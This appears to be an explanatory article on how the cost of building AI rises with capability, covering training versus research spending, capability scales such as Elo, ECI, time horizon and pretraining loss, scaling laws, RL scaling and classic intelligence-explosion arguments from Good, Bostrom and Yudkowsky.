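# The cost of building intelligence: how it rises with capability, and whether there is a threshold where self-improvement becomes cheap

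## What a cost curve for intelligence is

A cost curve for intelligence relates an AI system's level of capability to the cost of reaching that level at a given date. The cost can be measured in dollars, researchers' hours or compute, which is the amount of calculation a job takes. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and they also use "compute" to mean the hardware that does the calculating. Steel and electricity have cost curves too, with output measured in tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so people who disagree about its cost curve sometimes have different curves in mind.

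Most people who use a cost curve care about its slope. A company considering spending ten times more on its next model wants to know how much better that model will be. If AI systems take over improving AI, the slope also affects how fast they can progress, because it measures how much each further improvement costs.

### How developers make a model, and what they pay for

A language model starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly. The average error on text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model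 attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker grades the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A finished model can also use extra computation when it answers, by writing out long reasoning first or by making several attempts and keeping the best. This extra computation costs money with every question, whereas pretraining and reinforcement learning cost money once per model.

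Discussions of the cost of intelligence often conflate three different costs. Training cost is the cost of producing a model. Running cost, or inference cost, is the cost of having the finished model do a task. Research cost is the cost of learning how to build the next model, which covers experiments, failed runs and salaries.

The quoted price of a leading model often covers only the final training run, which produces the released version. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating training data, and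 models that were never released. The estimates depend on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without one family of models. Even so, these developers spent roughly four to ten times as much on R&D compute as on the final runs alone.

The right figure depends on who is paying. A developer at the frontier has to find out what works, while a follower can read the publications, study the leader's model or train on its output. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to need fewer experiments, but only one of the two followers they studied, MiniMax, fits that pattern.

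Total running costs are of a similar size. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published those estimates, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in expenses. Total inference spending grows with the number of customers, so it does not measure the cost of a single task.

### An invented example

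Suppose capability is measured by a score, and reaching a score of 50 costs $100 million. On a proportional curve, each point costs $2 million. On an exponential curve, the total cost might rise tenfold with every ten points. A curve that flattens might follow the exponential one up to a score of 60, then rise by only $20 million per point.

| Budget | Proportional | Exponential | Exponential to 60, then flatter |
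|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $1 billion | 500 | 60 | 60 |
| $10 billion | 5,000 | 70 | 510 |

Spending ten times as much multiplies the score by ten on the proportional curve and adds ten points on the exponential one. On the curve that flattens, the gain depends on how much the developer already spends. Going from $100 million to $1 billion adds ten points, and going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds 450. A developer who has never spent more than $1 billion has no data that could distinguish this curve from the plain exponential.

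The shape of each curve also depends on how capability is scored. If the developer replaces each score with ten times its base-10 logarithm, the proportional column becomes 17, 27 and 37. Each tenfold increase in budget then adds ten points, so the proportional curve becomes exponential although the machines are the same. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same objection to predictions of exponential growth in intelligence, because that growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

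The curve described so far is for a single date. It moves over time as chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need less compute. Suppose that every score on the exponential curve costs a third as much after a year. The same $100 million then buys a score of 54.8 instead of 50, and a developer that also triples its budget reaches 59.5. Someone who plots only the two budgets against the two scores will conclude that tripling the money buys 9.5 points, when on either year's curve it buys 4.8. This mistake is easy to make because budgets do grow at about this pace. OpenAI has committed some $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget.

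### What "threshold" can mean

Writers on AI use the word "threshold" for at least three different events. One is a capability jump, a point on the curve where a little more spending buys a large gain in ability, like the bend at 60 in the example. Another is cost parity, where an AI system does a job for less than a person would charge. Parity is mainly a matter of running cost, and it depends on wages as much as on machines. A third is the start of self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems do AI research well enough that each round of improvement brings the next one sooner, without any growth in human effort. The relevant cost for this third event is the cost of research.

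Any of these can happen without the others. The price of a task may fall by a third every year and drop below the going wage without any sudden change in the technology. A new model may do much better on hard problems and still cost more per problem than an expert. AI agents may do research for a tenth of a researcher's salary while progress slows, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of agents grows. And progress can speed up smoothly if AI does enough of the extra research. So neither a sudden rise in test scores nor a low price per task is evidence that AI research will come to sustain itself. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of the returns to research, usually written *r*, which is how much improvement each doubling of research input yields.

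Companies now plan around the self-sustaining kind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the disclosure document for Anthropic's share sale that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Where the question comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) described a cost curve in words in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to match the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor.

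Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its famous form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that a machine of only ordinary ability would indeed be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent.

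Bowden's objection is about cost parity. Good replied by claiming a capability jump, for which he gave no evidence. His explosion argument does not need the jump, but it does depend on how much better each machine's successor would be and how much work the successor would take, which he left out. If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, machines would keep getting better, but the total gain would stay below a fixed limit.

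The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the missing quantity a name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* restates it as the marginal cost of intelligence in units of work, which makes it the slope of the cost curve. On the flattening curve above, going from 59 to 60 costs about $206 million, and going from 60 to 61 costs $20 million. Recalcitrance falls by a factor of ten, so a team working at the same rate would progress ten times as fast.

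Bostrom thought that recalcitrance could well fall around the human level. A project might buy far more hardware once its system had proved its worth, a system that had just learned to read with understanding might absorb a large library within weeks, or a design might be ready except for one missing insight. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, one participant doubted that such easy gains would remain, because developers would have used cheap hardware and the internet's text on the way to human level. So far, events have supported this doubt about text, since pretraining uses a large part of the web before a model can do much of anything.

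Bostrom's argument does not require recalcitrance to fall, because effort may also rise. Past a point he called crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, and that if it rises in proportion, growth settles to a constant pace and there is no intelligence explosion. The algebra is right, but Benthall was wrong to add that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance (Bostrom expects it once the easy gains have gone). A cost curve alone therefore cannot show whether intelligence will explode. On the exponential curve in the example, each ten points cost ten times as much as the ten before. If a system ten points higher also does ten times as much research, the pace stays constant; if it does twenty times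 as much, the pace doubles with every ten points.

None of these quantities has a unit in Bostrom's book. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to treating intelligence as a single number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom's equations were "intended for illustration only" and that the single dimension was a simplification. That is a fair defence of the book, but it still gives forecasters nothing to measure.

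Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional mental work an AI system gets back when it puts its mental work into getting more computing power or better algorithms. He started with a simple case, the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but said explicitly that this was not an argument by analogy. The reactor's multiplication factor *k* was the average number of neutrons that one neutron eventually produced. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return determines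 whether growth sustains itself, but the speed of growth also depends on the generation time, which is how long each cycle takes.

Yudkowsky described three positions in these terms. In an "intelligence fizzle", gains in ability require exponentially more computing power, so AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann is possible but people remain cheaper. In an "intelligence combustion", AI becomes as cheap as people and gradually takes over a larger share of the world's mental work. Economic growth speeds up gradually, and no single system pulls far ahead of the others. In an "intelligence explosion", a system reinvests its gains in larger, faster and better-designed minds, too quickly for new chip factories to matter. He argued for the explosion, partly from the evolution of the human brain. But he presented the question as open, and proposed that each side next write down its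 return-on-investment curve and state which possibilities it thinks past observations have ruled out.

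## Choosing a scale on which to measure capability

Plotting the return curve that Yudkowsky asked for requires first defining a unit of capability. Researchers mostly use benchmark scores, Elo ratings, the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons or pretraining loss. These scales usually rank any two models in the same order, but the size of the gap between them often depends on the scale, and this changes the shape of the cost curve.

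### Benchmark scores and Elo ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Some questions are much harder than others, so a gain of one percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of ability. Scores are also limited at both ends. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and no model can get more than 100%. If one answer in twenty in the marking key is wrong, a perfect model gets 95%. Gains in percentage points must therefore slow eventually, even if models keep improving at the same pace.

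Statisticians stretch the two ends of the scale by converting a score *p* to its logit, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Each additional unit of logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. Going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.4, while going from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.4, since the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1. But the logit cannot add information that the test lacks. On a test of 200 questions, a model with two wrong answers has a logit of 4.6 and a model with one wrong answer has 5.3. That one question, which may have a faulty answer key, changes the logit more than going from 50% to 60% does. Both the raw score and the logit are too high if the model saw the questions during training.

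An Elo rating comes from contests. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players, and it predicts A's average result against B, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

After each game, both players' ratings move towards values that would have predicted the result better. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If we define playing strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, the rating is a logarithm of strength, and every 400 points multiplies strength by ten.

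Suppose a chess program gains 50 points a year, and each new version also plays a match against the original one.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the original | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same programs, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score almost stops rising after the first eight years. If each version cost ten times as much as the one eight years before it, an analyst using the odds could report that strength grows in proportion to spending, while an analyst using the expected score could report that returns have collapsed.

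An advantage of Elo ratings over test scores is that they have no built-in floor or ceiling. But they depend on who plays whom. A program's rating of 3,200 against other programs can't be compared with human ratings until the two groups have played each other. Near perfect play, most games end in draws, so better programs can no longer pull ahead. Some websites rate chatbots in a similar way, using users' votes between pairs of answers, but those ratings measure what voters like, which includes tone and length. Odds of winning also don't carry over to work that has no opponent, so a model that beats another 1,000 to 1 in coding contests is not a thousand times better as a programmer.

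### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. The method, item response theory, comes from human testing, and it works much like Elo with questions as the opponents. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones:

expected benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

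Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the published scores together. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should get 50%, a model at 150 should get 73%, and a model at 160 should get 88%. If the slope is 0.2, the model at 150 should get 88%. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method does not need every model to take every test, so it can link old and new models that share few benchmarks.

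The index's unit is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was about 0.6 units in an earlier version of the index and is 12.4 points on the present scale. The zero is also arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't change the shape of a curve, but changing the function fitted to the benchmarks or the mix of benchmarks can. The formula assumes that the same S-shaped function describes every benchmark. A different function could keep the models in nearly the same order but stretch some of the gaps between them. The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. Test writers choose tasks that current models can partly do, and since 2024 they have written many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.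 Models that are especially good at these tasks rise on the index, even if they have improved little at others.

### Time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time gets longer. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

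One more doubling means that a model can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate. The task length depends heavily on the success rate required. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour with 50% success and tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success.

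*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's results, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, so the horizon grows about tenfold each year. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The two charts show nearly the same trend, even though progress looks exponential on the first and steady on the second, because the logarithm of the horizon also rises in a straight line. If 14 ECI points correspond to a tenfold longer horizon, each doubling corresponds to about four points.

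The choice of scale can greatly change how large an improvement appears. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. Their ECI scores are 150 and 155, and METR put their horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. On the ECI, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. In minutes, it is larger than that entire earlier gain, because Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to the 293 that Opus 4.5 had reached. Few people would say that this one update achieved more than all the progress before it, which is a reason not to treat minutes of horizon as equal amounts of capability. Minutes can still be a useful unit for other purposes, since employers pay for labour by the hour.

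METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The fit therefore gives the logarithm of a time, and the exponential appears when METR converts it to minutes. The time people need also seems to grow very fast with difficulty. A mathematics student may recall one result in seconds and need weeks to prove another, so a modest gain in skill can cut the time for a task from weeks to hours.

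The tasks also limit the scale, since most involve software and have answers that a program can check. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* (2025) adds that METR's short tasks, such as a web search, tend to need little special knowledge, while the long ones, such as programming for machine learning, need a good deal of it. The scale therefore mixes the ability to keep working through a long task with knowledge of particular fields. It is also running short of long tasks, because adding one means paying a skilled person to work on it for days.

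### Pretraining loss

Loss is the only one of these scales that does not require test questions. Suppose a model gives the next three fragments of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the same quantity. If the loss is 0.1 lower, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct fragments is about 10% higher.

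Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for loss as a shared measure of capability. He describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Loss is practical because it changes smoothly, researchers can measure it on small models, and it does not reach a ceiling as test scores do. It does have a floor, because no one can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows exactly where that floor is.

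A loss figure applies only to the text it was measured on, though. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed set of its own code. Another developer's figures could be higher or lower simply because they were measured on different text. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, because it is averaged over those fragments. If a model's errors on a passage add up to 90, the loss is 0.90 when the tokenizer makes 100 fragments and 1.00 when it makes 90. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves that problem, but differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model whose training data resembles the test text will predict it better without being more capable in general. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly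 coming from data*, used ten simple benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on different years' data.

The most serious problem is that loss leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) raised this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, and the table adds Epoch's own scores.

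| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 127) and 18 points higher on Epoch's. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores well below o3. Most of o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

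Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The problem is worse for a cost curve, because a plot of pretraining cost against loss leaves out both the gain from o3's later training and the money spent on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also lie close together on OpenAI's chart. On Epoch's index they are 27 points apart. Loss is a poor measure of what a finished model can do, though it is still a good measure of what a pretraining budget buys.

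### How a scale can create a false threshold

Many useful jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If a model succeeds or fails at each of ten steps independently and cannot repair mistakes, its success rate on the whole task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in the budget halves the error per step.

| Budget | Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
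|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | 11% | almost 0 |
| $10 million | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| $100 million | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| $1 billion | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| $10 billion | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |

The model improves at the same rate throughout the table. A developer who tests it only on the hundred-step task will see no improvement for the first $100 million of spending and then a rapid rise, and may well report a threshold.

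The choice of scale is at the core of the dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and collected dozens of examples. In tests of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models' accuracy stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then rose sharply. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did no better than guessing up to about 10²² FLOP, and far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

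Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how answers are scored. They found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens (fragments of text) that would have to change to correct the answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. A larger test set showed that even the small models got exactly correct answers more often than chance. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

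Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual progress, and showed that loss on several of the tasks improved before the scores did. In a later post, Wei argued that all-or-nothing marking is right for many tasks, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. That is true of the sum's value to whoever asked for it, but the table above shows that the value of a machine's answers can jump while the machine improves gradually.

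Later work counts against the strongest form of the mirage argument, which holds that a continuous measure always removes the bend in a capability curve. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tested them throughout training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, results stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. This bend remained when the researchers used continuous measures. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer.

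It also makes such jumps partly predictable, because researchers can forecast loss. They still have to find the loss at which an ability appears, which usually requires a model that already has it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a way to avoid this for programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, instead of the rate itself, from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's result well on most of the problems it tried. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in ordinary models with up to four times the compute.

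Scores on multiple-choice tests remain difficult to predict. In a second paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to each of these as well as to the correct answer, and its overall loss does not determine those probabilities.

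### Rules for choosing

The choice of scale should depend on what the curve is for. A developer planning a pretraining run can use loss, as long as the text it is measured on, the tokenizer and the type of training data stay the same. Someone comparing finished models from different companies needs an index such as ECI. An employer needs the success rate on the actual job, judged against the reliability the job requires. If nobody has measured that, time horizon is a rough substitute.

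The scale must also extend well above the scores of the best current models. A benchmark on which they already score 95% cannot show how much capability a tenfold larger budget would add. An index can have the same problem less visibly, because its estimates become less precise as fewer tests remain hard for the best models. Epoch's 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. At a rate of 14 points a year, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress, so the index can barely distinguish models released three months apart.

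Finally, the analyst should redraw the curve on another reasonable scale and check which conclusions still hold. Statements about a fixed level usually do. For example, if a model that matches GPT-4 costs a tenth of what it did, that is true on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. Whether a trend is "exponential", "linear" or shows "diminishing returns" often depends on the scale, so a claim that uses these terms should name its scale. Claims about sudden changes need more than one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and found it in three. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reasoning models have gained most.

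## Measuring what it costs to train a system to a given level

Developers can forecast the cost of pretraining more precisely than any other part of a model's cost, because loss falls in a regular pattern as compute grows. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this pattern. Solving the formula for compute gives a cost curve that shows how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, with loss as the measure of capability.

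### Fitting a scaling law and solving it for cost

Researchers start with a series of compute budgets, all much smaller than the run they are planning. At each budget they train models of several sizes, because the same number of FLOP can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. They keep the lowest loss at each budget and fit

L = E + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The rest, L − E, is the removable part, and *b* measures how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Solving for C gives

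C = (a ÷ (L − E))^(1/b)

Suppose that E is 1.5, *a* is 100 and *b* is 0.1. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP then reaches a loss of 2.5, of which 1.0 is removable. Getting the loss down to 2.0 takes about 10²³ FLOP, and getting it down to 1.75 takes about 10²⁶. Each halving of the removable part multiplies the compute by 2^(1/b), which is 1,024 here. The factor depends heavily on *b*:

| Exponent *b* | Compute to cut the removable loss by 10% | Compute to halve it | Cost of halving it, from a $10 million run |
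|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2 times | 1,050,000 times | $10 trillion |
| 0.10 | 2.9 times | 1,024 times | $10 billion |
| 0.15 | 2.0 times | 102 times | $1 billion |

Progress never becomes cheap along this curve. Each halving costs a fixed multiple of what the previous one cost and removes half as much loss. If pretraining has a threshold, it must come from what a model can do at a given loss, or from new methods that change the formula.

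### Why two famous scaling laws disagree

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that loss falls as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for the amount of text. Doubling the size cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text by about 6%. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text. When size and text are best balanced, these give an exponent for compute of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

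Most of the gap between the exponents 0.05 and 0.15 comes from E, the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Kaplan's team fitted the total loss with no floor, while Hoffmann's team estimated a floor of 1.69 and fitted the loss above it. At a loss of 2.5, only about a third of the loss is above that floor, so an exponent of 0.15 on that part looks like 0.05 on the total. On Kaplan's law, a millionfold increase in compute halves the total loss, while on Hoffmann's, a hundredfold increase halves the part above the floor.

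The teams also gave different advice on how to use a larger budget. Under Kaplan's law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team concluded, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, that model size and text should grow at the same rate, which means about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller towards the end of a training run. Kaplan's team had used a schedule of one length for runs of different lengths, which made the short runs look worse than they should have. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left the final layer out of its compute count, used too long a warm-up for small models and not tuned the training settings to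 each model's size. A developer who followed the 2020 advice trained too large a model on too little text, and so spent more than necessary to reach a given loss.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu convert compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. For Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the assumed range is 15% to 35% in pretraining, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. The most favourable assumptions give $12 million and the least favourable give $56 million, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two even when the FLOP count is exact. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of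 the time generating answers, so each FLOP costs more.

The hourly price also depends on the contract. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The company blamed this mainly on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

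For a developer that owns its chips, the usual measure is amortised cost, which spreads the price of the hardware over its working life and counts only the share a training run uses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it lasted five years, the site would cost $8.5 billion a year, including operation, and a 90-day run using all of it would cost about $2.1 billion.

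*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the amortised cost of hardware and energy at about $40 million for training GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. With staff included, chips and staff were the two largest costs, at tens of millions of dollars each, and energy was only 2% to 6% of the total. The paper found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), and projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

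More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute by a factor of 5. Cheaper chips would roughly explain the difference between the two rates, since performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

The cost of the largest runs with public estimates has grown more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026, the record rose about tenfold to hundreds of millions of dollars, equivalent to doubling each year. Missing data probably explain part of the shortfall, because developers publish little about their latest models. In mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch was still Grok 4, which xAI had trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released a year earlier.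 A 2026 run costing more than $1 billion would fit the trend and the size of current data centres, but no public estimate confirms one.

Companies' total spending is easier to document. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is an upper limit on what the company spent developing models.

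Experiments make up most of the development cost. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending at three companies. At those shares, a $400 million final run implies $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion of R&D compute spending. Leaving out the experiments barely affects the slope of a cost curve if their share stays constant, because every point is too low by the same factor. But if each generation needs proportionally more experiments than the last, a curve drawn from final runs will be too flat as well as too low. The estimates cover only three companies, each for about a year, which is too little data to show whether the share is changing.

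### How reinforcement learning scales

Early reasoning models needed little reinforcement learning (RL). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this phase was ending and that further gains would be extremely expensive.

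His argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL takes 100 times 100, or 10,000, times the compute. The training curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

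Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that matching the resulting improvement by letting a model answer for longer takes about 1,000 times as much compute to run it, or three factors of ten. RL would need twice as many factors of ten, which means a million times as much RL compute.

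OpenAI could afford the first increases in RL compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Progress is therefore nearly free at first and then becomes much more expensive, the opposite of the pattern Good and Bostrom imagined. A forecast based on the early increases would greatly underestimate the cost of later ones.

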